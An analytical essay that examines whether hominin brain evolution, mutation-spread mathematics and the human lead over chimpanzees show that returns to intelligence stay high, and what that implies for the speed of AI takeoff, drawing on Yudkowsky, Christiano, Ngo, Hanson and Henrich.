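Early in the model's brain expansion, a slightly larger brain increases a female's fitness once all its indirect effects are included. By the time brains reach human size, a slightly smaller one would be better. The smaller brain doesn't evolve, because genes in the model control how energy is divided at each age and can't adjust brain size separately from everything else. Brain size in this model can therefore stop changing at a point where the last bit of brain reduces fitness overall, whereas growth in the square-root model stops where the last bit's benefit and harm are equal.

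It is hard to infer from fossils what intelligence was worth, because a trait that grew may have been favoured by selection or may have grown along with something else that was. Body size raises the same problem. Aiello cites work by Mark Grabowski suggesting that selection for larger brains alone could have enlarged bodies too. González-Forero discusses an earlier study with a similar conclusion, but objects that it assumed selection on other traits didn't matter and that genetic correlations stayed constant for millions of years.

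Some biological evidence links brains to fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite studies showing that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis. But a gene can be active in two organs without enlarging both, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### How far to trust the model

The finding that larger brains evolved as a by-product follows partly from the model's assumption of constant mortality, which leaves out any effect of brain size on survival. In the guppy experiment, large-brained females survived a predator better. If larger brains also helped hominins avoid leopards, selection would have favoured them directly.

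The model also can't test sexual selection, because its females reproduce by cloning and there are no males to choose from. Partners are always the same age, so the model leaves out learning from experienced elders, which is central to the cultural explanation. Efficiency can never exceed 100%, so two partners can't bring down a large animal that would feed them far better than anything they could get alone. The finding that cooperation shrinks brains applies to pooling skills with a peer and is compatible with Aiello's argument that mothers of large-brained children needed help.

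The good fit to adult sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had only two numbers to match for each species, brain size and body size, and could adjust three proportions (the fourth is whatever remains) and choose between the two kinds of returns. The failures are more informative. With the other inputs fixed, no mix of challenges produced a human-sized brain under strongly diminishing returns.

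Twelve of the model's 26 inputs, including the brain's energy use, come from measurements. The researchers set five others by hand, including those that describe the returns on learning, so that the model's growth curves would resemble real ones. The model produces a long childhood and an adolescence with mostly the right timing, but this is only a partial test because the researchers tuned it to human growth. González-Forero reports that changing a single important input can make the predicted brain size collapse.

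The outcome also depends on the ancestor's body size. Under the *Homo sapiens* conditions, ancestors that develop large bodies evolve human-sized brains, while those with small bodies can lose their brains almost entirely. When females face only ecological challenges, larger brains evolve whether the ancestor's body is large or small.

The model does worse on how brains changed over time. If each of its evolutionary steps lasts 11,500 years, *Homo sapiens* takes about the right time to evolve, but *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early. The simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles, which is hard to reconcile with the growth that Puschel and colleagues found within species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles attribute some of these problems to switching the conditions suddenly when they probably changed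 gradually. They also have not calibrated the model's timescale against real data.

Several kinds of data could show that the model is wrong. McElreath asks for more measurements of how skills increase with age. If hunter-gatherers' food returns stopped rising early in life, even though they kept learning from skilled elders, that would be evidence against the proposed link between culture and weakly diminishing returns. Geneticists could check whether variants that enlarge the brain also increase fertility later in life, although the effect today might differ from the effect in the Ice Age.

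Fossils of children would provide another test. In the model, *Homo habilis* reaches its adult brain size at two or three, *Homo erectus* at seven or eight, and Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* only after twelve. Brain scans suggest that total brain volume in living people does peak at around twelve, though older studies found that children reach at least 90% of adult size by five to seven. If palaeontologists found several *Homo erectus* children who had died at about four with fully grown brains, the model's account of that species would be wrong.

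## Does the growth of the human brain show that returns held up?

Yudkowsky thinks the growth of hominin brains is evidence about intelligence in general, and not just about the bodies and diets of apes. He sees no sign of diminishing returns in it, and takes this as a reason to expect large returns when AI systems start to improve AI systems. His argument has four premises:

1. Better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, could have let hominins do the same thinking with smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have kept paying for itself.
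2. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*.
3. If improvements had become much harder to find, other species would have had time to catch up, and none did.
4. Mutations that bring only a tiny benefit rarely spread, so the ones that improved the human brain must have brought more than that.

The premises rule out some very pessimistic views, such as the view that each small gain in intelligence needs ten times as much brain. They are still consistent with a wide range of milder diminishing returns.

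### Why better algorithms might have shrunk the brain

Suppose a mutation lets a hominin do the same thinking with 19% of its body's energy instead of 20%. Its descendants could think as well as it did and keep the saving, or they could evolve to think so much more that their brains use more energy than before the mutation. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people sometimes use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting overall.

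Yudkowsky infers that hominins followed the second path, so both the cognitive return on brain tissue and the fitness return on intelligence must have stayed significant. He also believes their algorithms improved. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so he thinks humans would have evolved in far less time if enlarging an australopith's brain had been enough. Brain size did change quickly in the guppies, but its slow growth in hominins could also mean that their food supply improved slowly.

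An extension of the square-root model can test the inference. Let e be the amount of useful thinking that each unit of brain does, so that a brain of size b does x = eb in total. If F(x) is the benefit in fitness and each unit of brain costs c, the animal's net gain is

F(eb) − cb.

Growth pays until one more unit of brain adds only as much as it costs, which happens when

e × F′(eb) = c,

where F′ is the slope of the benefit curve. Better algorithms have two opposite effects on the left side. They raise e, because each unit of brain does more. But they also lower F′, because the animal already does more thinking with the brain it has, and a little more is worth less to it. The balance depends on how sharply the curve flattens:

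σ = −x × F″(x)/F′(x).

This number is roughly the percentage by which the value of a little more thinking falls when total thinking rises by 1%. Constant returns give σ = 0, and any σ above 0 means diminishing returns. Differentiating the condition for the best size shows that a 1% rise in efficiency changes brain size by about

(1/σ − 1)%.

Brains therefore grow only if σ is below 1. Doubling e has very different effects on three benefit curves that all have diminishing returns:

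| Benefit curve | Cost per unit | σ | Best size at e = 1 | Best size at e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| ln x | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 − exp(−x) | 0.1 | equal to x | 2.30 | 1.50 |

If only the algorithms changed, the growth of hominin brains rules out the last two curves over the range where brains grew. It doesn't rule out the square-root curve, under which the hundredth unit of thinking is worth only about a twentieth as much as the first.

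σ must have been below 1, but the more the algorithms improved, the closer to 1 it was. If σ stayed constant while brains tripled in size, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency implies a σ of about 0.39, a tenfold improvement implies 0.68, and a hundredfold improvement implies 0.81. Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which would put σ closer to 1 and make brain growth weaker evidence that returns held up. He accepts that we can infer very little from that growth about the exact shape of the curve.

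He also concludes, more modestly, that getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a brain a hundred times larger, even with better algorithms. This is clearly right, and it is a good answer to the claim that every steady gain in intelligence must take exponentially more hardware. But it can't show how much intelligence a larger brain would add if the algorithms stayed the same.

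### Growth first, shrinkage later

With the third benefit curve, the best brain size rises and then falls as algorithms improve, even though the curve itself doesn't change. When algorithms are very poor, at e = 0.15, the best size is 2.70. It grows to 3.68 at e = 0.27, but falls back to 2.30 by e = 1. It grows at first because the animal does so little thinking that more is very valuable, and shrinks later because the animal already does nearly all the thinking it can use.

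Returns could therefore have fallen almost to zero by the end of a long period of brain growth. Evidence from early *Homo* may be of little use for judging returns at the human level.

Yudkowsky concedes something close to this in a footnote. He finds it plausible that fitness returns have levelled off so much that better algorithms have recently led to brains that need fewer resources, rather than to larger brains. If so, he writes, either the fitness return or the cognitive return must have levelled off significantly compared with earlier periods. He adds that people need not have become less intelligent. The same is true in the model, where the table shows total thinking rising from 2.30 to 3.00 even as the brain shrinks from 2.30 to 1.50.

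This concession matters only if human brains did shrink, which researchers dispute. But it concerns the part of the curve nearest to human intelligence, which anyone planning to build a smarter mind needs to know about.

### What if food became cheaper?

Everything so far assumes that c stayed the same, which it probably didn't. Meat contains more energy than most plants, and cooking makes food easier to digest. Eating more meat or starting to cook could have reduced how much fitness hominins lost by feeding a larger brain.

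When the cost c falls by 1%, the best brain size rises by about (1/σ)%. A fall in c therefore makes brains grow however sharply returns diminish, even if algorithms don't improve at all. To triple the brain, c has to fall to 58% of its old level with the square-root curve, to a third with the logarithm, and to a hundredth with the third curve when e = 1.

A fall in c to a third of its earlier value does not seem absurd, because c measures lost fitness rather than calories. A mother who is often close to starving loses a lot by feeding a brain that uses more energy, while one who usually has food to spare loses much less. A fall to a hundredth is very hard to believe. Cheaper food could therefore explain the whole tripling with logarithmic benefits, which Yudkowsky's inference would exclude, but probably not with benefits that had nearly run out.

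The uses of intelligence changed too. Doubling the value of every bit of thinking affects brain size in the same way as halving c. Cleverer rivals, more knowledge to learn, or longer lives (as Robson argues in a passage quoted by Econlib) could have made thinking more valuable. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only after the returns on learning began to diminish more slowly. Each of these changes moves the curve, so none of them shows that returns held up along a fixed one.

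González-Forero found that brains can grow as a by-product of selection on fertility. This further weakens the inference that returns held up, although larger brains were still useful in the model.

### Did later improvements take longer?

Yudkowsky gives 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He anticipates the objection that these names mark arbitrary points in the fossil record, so the second interval could be shorter because less changed in it. He replies, admitting that he is hand-waving, that tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes suggest progress at a steady or slightly increasing pace.

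Average brain volumes support him on this point, because they show nothing like a tenfold slowdown. At the growth rates calculated earlier, average brain volume would have taken about 3.8 million years to double before *Homo habilis* and only about 1.3 million between *Homo heidelbergensis* and Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Hubbe and Harvati found stasis in braincase size, which would undermine any such trend, but their finding rests on very few groups of skulls.

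But the return on selection depends on the amount of selection, not the number of years. Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains almost certainly intensified. Armour may decide a contest between two scorpions, but the better brain is more likely to decide one between two humans. He considers the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*.

Between those two periods, the growth rate rose about threefold in percentage terms and about sevenfold in cubic centimetres. By either measure, each unit of selection produced less growth in the later period if selection for larger brains became ten times stronger, but more if it only doubled. No one has measured how much selection intensified, so the pace of growth can't show whether the return on selection was falling.

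Yudkowsky accepts that the return on selection was probably less impressive than the return on time. He argues that it could still have been constant, if stronger selection caused all of the acceleration. That is possible, but it doesn't show that returns did not diminish. He then uses the mathematics of mutations to put a limit on how far returns could have fallen.

### How a useful mutation spreads

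Take again a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000. At first, only one individual carries it, and it can easily vanish by bad luck. If carriers leave an average of 1.03 copies each, with the usual random variation, the chance p that the mutation survives satisfies

1 − p = exp(−1.03p).

The solution is about 5.8%, which the usual formula, 2s, rounds to 6%.

If the mutation survives, it spreads by about 3% a generation while it is rare. Going from one carrier to half the population takes about ln(500,000)/0.03, or 437 generations. The old version of the gene then declines from half the population to its last carrier at the same rate, which takes another 437 generations, for a total of about 875.

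Yudkowsky did the same calculation in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) and got 2,763 generations for a 1% advantage in a population of a million. *Evolution 14 how a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007) cites a figure of 2,900 from Wen-Hsiung Li's textbook *Molecular Evolution*. The two figures agree if Li counted two copies of the gene in each individual.

Smaller advantages make evolution slower in two ways. Each mutation takes longer to spread, and more of them are lost before one succeeds. The essay assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA letters in each generation, so in a population of 500,000 any particular mutation appears about once in 200 generations. The average waits are then:

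| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Wait for a mutation that succeeds (generations) | Time to spread (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 3,300 | 875 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 33,000 | 8,700 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 330,000 | 87,000 |

Hominin brains tripled in size over about 160,000 generations. Any given mutation with a 0.03% fitness advantage would probably not have spread through the population in that time. Yudkowsky concludes that the benefits of individual mutations can't have become very small, or hominins would hardly have evolved at all.

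Such a limit exists, but it is loose. If a thousand different mutations would each bring a 0.03% advantage, a successful one will appear about every 330 generations, and many can spread at the same time. Selection can also act on existing variation, as it apparently did in the guppies.

Very weak advantages can also matter. In *Seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, an online discussion of the 2007 essay, a commenter gives a fuller formula for the chance of spreading:

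(1 − exp(−2s))/(1 − exp(−4Ns)).

By this formula, a mutation with a 0.0025% advantage is about 1.6 times as likely to spread through a population of 10,000 as one with no effect. Selection makes almost no difference only when the advantage is well below that level. The benefit per mutation could therefore fall far below 3% before selection stopped working, although progress would slow.

### Fitness is not intelligence

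The mathematics of mutations also concerns the wrong quantity. A mutation spreads because of its effect on fitness, which depends on both how much intelligence the mutation adds and how much fitness each unit of intelligence brings.

Suppose that early mutations each added one unit of intelligence, and that a unit raised fitness by 1%. Later mutations each added only a fifth of a unit, but by then a unit raised fitness by 5%. Every mutation would have had the same 1% advantage and spread equally fast, even though the later ones added 80% less intelligence.

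Competition for clever mates could produce this pattern, and Yudkowsky accepts that, to the extent it did, we should expect less from the same improvement in a machine. But he thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of brain growth to infer diminishing returns.

He is right that it would be a coincidence for the two changes to cancel exactly, but this explanation doesn't require that. Almost any large increase in the value of intelligence could hide a smaller fall in what each mutation added. His stronger reply is that long, intense selection for intelligence should have produced a very large gap between humans and chimpanzees, even without increasing returns. He thinks a small gap, intense selection and negligible benefits per mutation cannot all be true.

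Some evolutionary steps also have to happen in order, as with the greyhounds' gene variants A and B. In the 2007 essay, B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of A. While only 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. If each step takes about a thousand generations, only about 240 steps could have happened one after another in the roughly 240,000 generations since our line split from the chimpanzee line.

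Yudkowsky uses this limit to explain why human brains look so much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, even if selection on them became far stronger. Stronger selection can speed up each step and work on more independent improvements at once, but it can't make B useful before A exists. A thousand times as much selection would therefore probably bring much less than a thousand times as much progress. This diminishing return on selection comes from the way genes spread, whereas an engineer who wants both A and B can build them together.

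### Why did no other species catch up?

Yudkowsky also argues that diminishing returns would make it surprising for one species to get so far ahead. If complex grammar had been much harder to evolve than a few simple words, chimpanzees could have evolved the simple words during the long time hominins needed to evolve the grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species have, though none has become so much more poisonous than the others that it dominates.

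Diminishing returns narrow gaps between competitors. If intelligence grows in proportion to selection for it, a species that has had a quarter as much selection as its competitor is a quarter as intelligent. If it grows with the square root of selection, the same species is half as intelligent. But a species that has had no selection for language won't catch up, however intelligence grows with selection.

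In a related objection, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that chimpanzees were never mainly selected for making technology or accumulating knowledge, so it isn't surprising that they are bad at both. The traits that selection favors can also change quickly when an animal's way of life changes. An apparent leap in intelligence may then reflect that change in selection rather than unusually good returns.

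Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and found it plausible but far from fully convincing. He considered three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important, stressing that his numbers were very rough. He gave 45% to evolution not having selected for these skills directly, 40% to the skills not being very useful without human-level abilities in other areas, and 15% to the skills being too complex for other animals to evolve.

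In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that even an accidental success shows something about what is possible. Evolution made a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape and produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants, though none of its ancestors had been selected for that. So some small changes to a brain must bring very wide abilities. This seems right, but the existence of at least one such change doesn't show that more are possible beyond the human level.

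The premise that hominins had no close rivals is also doubtful. Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages of *Homo* in which brains grew separately. For most of the last half million years, the leading hominins had close competitors, much as Yudkowsky would expect if returns diminished. These hominins may have had similar brains mainly because they inherited them from recent common ancestors. But if our species later displaced its rivals, their absence today is weak evidence about how hard it was to improve intelligence.

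### Did selection stop where returns ran out?

Other people think the same history suggests the opposite, that returns ran out at about the human level. They argue that intelligence made humans dominant, so selection must have pushed it up until more of it stopped being useful, and they point out that brains then stopped growing.

This argument assumes that brain tissue had almost no drawbacks, which isn't true. If our ancestors were near their equilibrium brain size, the last few grams must have benefited them a lot, or selection would have removed that tissue. If brains stopped growing because the drawbacks were large, that is evidence that marginal returns were still substantial at that point.

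The argument also assumes that what is good for the species is good for the individual. Christiano points out that intelligence greatly helps groups of humans, but selection acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing their knowledge to the next generation. If one person invents a better trap and the whole camp copies it, the inventor gets only a small part of the reproductive benefit. Selection could then stop increasing intelligence long before the group stopped gaining from it. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, reputed to be perhaps the cleverest person ever, had only one child.

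How brains work gives a better reason to expect diminishing cognitive returns in biological tissue than the fact that brains stopped growing. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Communication already uses 80% of the human cortex's energy. In TechRadar's *Humanity may have hit the pinnacle of evolution*, the psychiatrist Ed Bullmore argues that becoming smarter takes better connections between brain areas, and that these connections soon run short of energy and space.

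### Should engineers find it easier than evolution did?

Yudkowsky finally applies the argument to engineering. Natural selection lacks foresight and needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread each improvement. He compares this to a world in which every 2% improvement in car engines since the Model T had only a 4% chance of being adopted and took a thousand generations to adopt. If such a slow process could get from apes to humans, he argues, people who plan ahead should find each stage no harder than evolution did, although evolution started hundreds of millions of years earlier.

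Even if this is true, engineers' progress need not follow the same curve as evolution's. Yudkowsky considers a case where engineers take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Both stages would be far quicker than in evolution, but the second would take longer than the first, whereas evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*.

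He would be astonished by this outcome, because anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* brain would already have built nearly all the parts of a human one. He calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". The one explanation he allows is that engineers might have matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks with methods that, like those of chess programs, don't extend to the rest of what humans do.

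That exception may matter. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky himself said that AI systems such as GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". They could handle a wider range of problems than an animal at a similar stage, but with less depth. If AI developers are taking a different route from evolution, how long each stage of human evolution took is a poor guide to how long each stage of AI development will take.

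Foresight may also help AI developers less than it helps people who design engines. Ngo points out that an automatic process does most of the detailed design of modern AI systems by adjusting their internal settings, and that researchers don't understand those details well. He thinks this process could miss useful abilities for some of the same reasons evolution did. Developers can still work much faster than evolution, because they can test and change a system without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

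There is no evolutionary record of intelligence above the human level. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for the difficulty of improving intelligence to rise sharply just above the point that humans happened to reach. That is a fair starting assumption, since the energy an ape's brain needs has no obvious connection with how hard it is to find better algorithms. But the assumption is also consistent with difficulty having risen gradually all along, which the growth of hominin brains doesn't rule out.

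## How much of the human lead over chimpanzees is individual intelligence?

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have landed on the Moon. If the larger brain explains most of the human lead over chimpanzees, the returns on intelligence look enormous, and a mind somewhat more intelligent than ours might get a similar lead over us. But no astronaut could have built a rocket alone, and the returns on a better brain look much more modest if most of the lead comes from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years.

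The timing of human progress suggests that accumulated knowledge explains much of the human lead over chimpanzees. According to *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the most advanced chimpanzee technology ten thousand years ago was a twig for pulling termites out of a mound, and it still is today. In the same period, humans went from stone tools to spacecraft, although their brains did not grow and may have shrunk. But chimpanzees had the same ten thousand years, so something about individual humans must have made the accumulation possible.

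### Apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze. The children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from each other.

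| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and twice as well on the social ones. The largest gap was in copying. Most children could solve a simple but non-obvious problem after watching someone else solve it, and hardly any apes could.

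The children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks partly because of how the experiment was designed. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose children at an age when their physical skills roughly match a chimpanzee's. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had years of brain growth ahead. Older children would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees on both kinds of task. The experiment can show which human skills develop early, but not how intelligent adult humans would be without culture.

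The tie also depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. It was one of four tasks about cause and effect. On the other three, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability might be a broader ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair to the apes. A human tested every participant, so only the children dealt with their own species. The children also had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They reported that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that the tester's species mattered, and that the children were shyer than the apes during testing. They also admitted that experts might disagree about their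 social tasks, which they had chosen for their relevance to human culture.

Even if the social gap is real, good social skills are not enough to produce technology. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks like these and worse on physical ones, but they have no technology.

### People without the right knowledge

Explorers have unintentionally tested what a human brain can do without local knowledge. In 1854, the US Navy officer Isaac Strain led an expedition into the rainforest of Darién, in what is now Panama. His men were motivated and cooperative and set out well supplied, but they got lost and several died. They could not make fishhooks or canoes, or work out which fruits and seeds were safe to eat. The Cuna people had lived well in the same forest for centuries, and so had monkeys with much smaller brains.

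In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that was a staple food of the local Yandruwandha. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that removed most of its harmful effects, but the explorers skipped some of the steps. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like these to argue that people survive mainly on inherited know-how. The explorers were bad at improvising solutions to local problems, the ability that some psychologists think let humans spread across the world. But they had only weeks to learn and were already weak from hunger. The Cuna's ancestors had many generations to learn what was edible, and they still needed human brains to learn it.

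Apes that grow up among people provide the opposite test, because they have access to human culture without a human brain. Kanzi, a bonobo raised at a research centre in the United States, learned to follow unfamiliar spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child, but children go on to learn far more. The apes in the 2007 experiment had also grown up in close contact with people, yet they learned little from watching the demonstrations.

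### The collective brain

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, not from innate brainpower. They call such a community a collective brain. The cultural brain hypothesis uses similar ideas to explain why brains grew, but the collective brain idea is about what a group can achieve with the brains it has.

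A small model shows how this might work. It is a simpler relative of one that Henrich published in 2004. Suppose that every young person in a group learns to build canoes by copying the best builder, whose skill is B points. On average, the learners acquire only a fraction f of that skill. Some do better than average through luck or experiment, and the best of them beats the average by g points. The best builder in the next generation therefore has a skill of

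fB + g.

Skill stops changing when the loss from imperfect copying, (1 − f)B, equals g. The level that the group can sustain is therefore

B = g/(1 − f).

A larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional builder, so g rises with group size. Suppose it is 10 points with 10 learners, 20 with 100 and 30 with 1,000. The group can then sustain these levels of skill:

| Learners | Copying keeps 50% | Copying keeps 90% | Copying keeps 95% |
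|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 300 | 600 |

Adding people has diminishing returns here, because each tenfold increase in the group adds the same number of points. But better copying has increasing returns, since going from 90% to 95% doubles the skill any group can sustain, and going from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again. So a small improvement in each person's ability to learn can make a large difference to the group.

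*Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites a similar result. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, it passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about 20. Ngo suggests that culture might therefore have become useful quite abruptly once our ancestors could copy well enough. In the online discussion, a commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can pass on might rise smoothly. Catching a fish, for example, might become teachable long before building a house does. Ngo accepted the point but thought accuracy matters more when one skill depends on another.

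### Islands and toolkits

If the collective-brain idea is right, larger populations should have more complex technology. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by counting the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten island societies in Oceania used around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. A line fitted to all ten societies on logarithmic scales implies that a society with ten times as many people had roughly twice as many kinds of tools.

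Contact with other islands may also matter. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people but frequent contact with its neighbours, had 43 kinds of tools, while the more isolated Manus, with 13,000 people, had 28. But the Trobriand Islands, also well connected, had only 19. Ten societies are too few to separate the effect of population from that of other differences between the islands. Mark Collard and colleagues found no link between population and toolkits among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits seemed to depend more on how risky their food supply was.

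Tasmania is the most disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had only a few thousand people, with a much simpler toolkit than mainlanders had. Archaeologists have found bone tools and many fish bones in older deposits, but hardly any of either in deposits from the last few thousand years. Henrich argued in 2004 that the isolated population was too small to maintain its most difficult skills.

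In the canoe model, a group that copies at 95% and shrinks from 1,000 learners to 100 gradually falls from 600 points to 400, even though nobody becomes less intelligent. Half of that loss takes about 14 generations, or 350 years.

Critics such as Dwight Read think that the Tasmanians' technology suited their circumstances. The Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and land animals provided more food for less work. In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Collard and others also questioned the assumption that everyone copies the best expert, because children in small societies learn many skills from their parents. If children learn only from their parents, they gain little from a brilliant canoe builder on the other side of the island, so a larger population helps much less. The Tasmanian evidence therefore supports the collective brain only weakly. The last ten thousand years of human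 history are much stronger evidence that knowledge can grow without larger brains.

### Can the same gain happen twice?

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson says we already understand the key difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is that humans can save and build on knowledge that used to disappear when its owner died. He estimates that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar amount. Farming and industry did so without any obvious change in brains. Hanson suspects that industry depended on networks of specialists who could share what they knew. Trade spreads the benefits further, because someone who buys a pot gains from the potter's skill without learning it.

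If Hanson is right, a more intelligent machine would not automatically repeat humans' success. He asks whether anything valuable that could accumulate is still continually being lost.

In response to this objection, Yudkowsky accepts that electricity is not the achievement of any single brain, but he also gives the reply that culture itself needs good brains. Chimpanzees whose brains were connected so that they could transfer skills directly would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Better brains and better communication each depended on the other.

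That reply leaves open whether the gain can happen again. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once. Yudkowsky imagines a thousand individuals who pool just 1% of their thinking outcompeting a hundred million who pool nothing. But a thousand who pool everything might still lose to a hundred million who pool 1%, because most of the benefit came from the first 1%.

He doubts that this describes humans. If speech had already brought most of the benefit, the printing press should have added little, but it seems to have led to larger gains than writing did. This is modest evidence, because the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries after printing and had many other causes. It suggests that people can gain a lot more by sharing knowledge better, but it is little help in estimating what they would gain from better brains.

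Machines might share knowledge much better than people do. Yudkowsky suggests imagining thousands of Einsteins who could copy complete skills from each other's minds. This may also answer Hanson, since most of an expert's skill still dies with the expert. In the canoe model, perfect copying removes the ceiling, and the best skill rises by g in every generation. Progress then speeds up only if g rises, which requires more learners or more inventive ones.

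Yudkowsky also considers a one-time gain in generality. Humans can think about the number thirty-seven, and chimpanzees apparently can't. On this view, perhaps a mind at our level can understand anything, which would leave nothing further to gain. He finds this less convincing than the argument about communication, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. They could follow written instructions for solving the equations, but they still wouldn't understand the subject. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but not that they crossed all of them. That seems reasonable, though we can't infer from the human lead over chimpanzees how far away the next threshold is.

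### What was evolution selecting for?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that before people build a very powerful AI, they will build slightly worse versions that already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because their brains are something like a slightly worse version of ours, yet their technology is far worse than ours.

Christiano does not accept chimpanzees as a counterexample, because evolution was not mainly selecting them for technology. He expects the usefulness of AI systems to improve more smoothly, because people will judge those systems by how useful they are. A commenter in the discussion of Ngo's essay compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast. His skill at algebra would jump suddenly, but only because he had spent the previous years on physics, and his general mathematical ability might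 have improved steadily throughout.

Ngo replies that AI researchers can also overlook simple and powerful ideas for a long time, as when many of them dismissed neural networks after a critical book in 1969. He doubts that anyone would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from cultural learning without having seen an example. He gave only a 30% probability that people will continually pursue all the simple changes that would make AI much more useful. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to infer a universal law from the human leap. Whether AI progress will be smooth depends on whether developers test for the abilities that turn out to matter, and we can't learn that from the history of apes.

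*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes another difference. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once culture let each generation keep what the last one had learned, rapid progress was almost inevitable. AI developers don't start from that position, because they can train a new model on what humans have written. Hanson's question still applies to whatever a model works out while people are using it, which is lost unless someone saves it.

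### Why nobody can divide the credit

Yudkowsky compares the human lead to the return on an investment portfolio. For a given total return, the more that came from stocks, the less came from bonds. Similarly, the more of the human lead we attribute to writing or a large population, the less we can attribute to better brains. The comparison works if the contributions are added together, but in the canoe model they multiply.

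Suppose a group of apes has 10 learners who keep half of the best skill, so it sustains 20 points. A human group has 1,000 learners who keep 95%, so it sustains 600. A larger group alone would take the apes from 20 to 60, and better copying alone would take them from 20 to 200. Those gains total 220 points, but the difference between the groups is 580. The other 360 points exist only if a group has both advantages. Better copying accounts for 31% of the difference if we count it before group size and 93% if we count it after, and neither figure is more correct.

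The multipliers don't have this problem, because better copying multiplies the apes' skill by 10 and a larger group multiplies it by 3, whichever comes first. But nobody has measured these multipliers for real humans and chimpanzees. They also affect each other, because a group with better tools can feed more people. And copying is partly individual intelligence, since intelligence here includes learning.

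The evidence indicates that nearly all of the difference between an Ice Age forager and an astronaut comes from accumulated knowledge and larger, better-connected populations, apart from any small genetic changes. It does not show how much of the earlier difference between a chimpanzee and the forager comes from individual intelligence. Explorers with human brains starved without the right knowledge, and apes surrounded by human knowledge learned little of it, so neither intelligence nor knowledge helped much alone.

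A machine more intelligent than people could learn from everything we have written down, and having that much knowledge to use would make even a modest advantage in intelligence matter more. But people have that knowledge too, and chimpanzees don't. The human lead over chimpanzees therefore probably overstates the lead that intelligence alone would give a machine over us. A large population of such machines that could copy each other's skills perfectly might have an advantage in both intelligence and shared knowledge.

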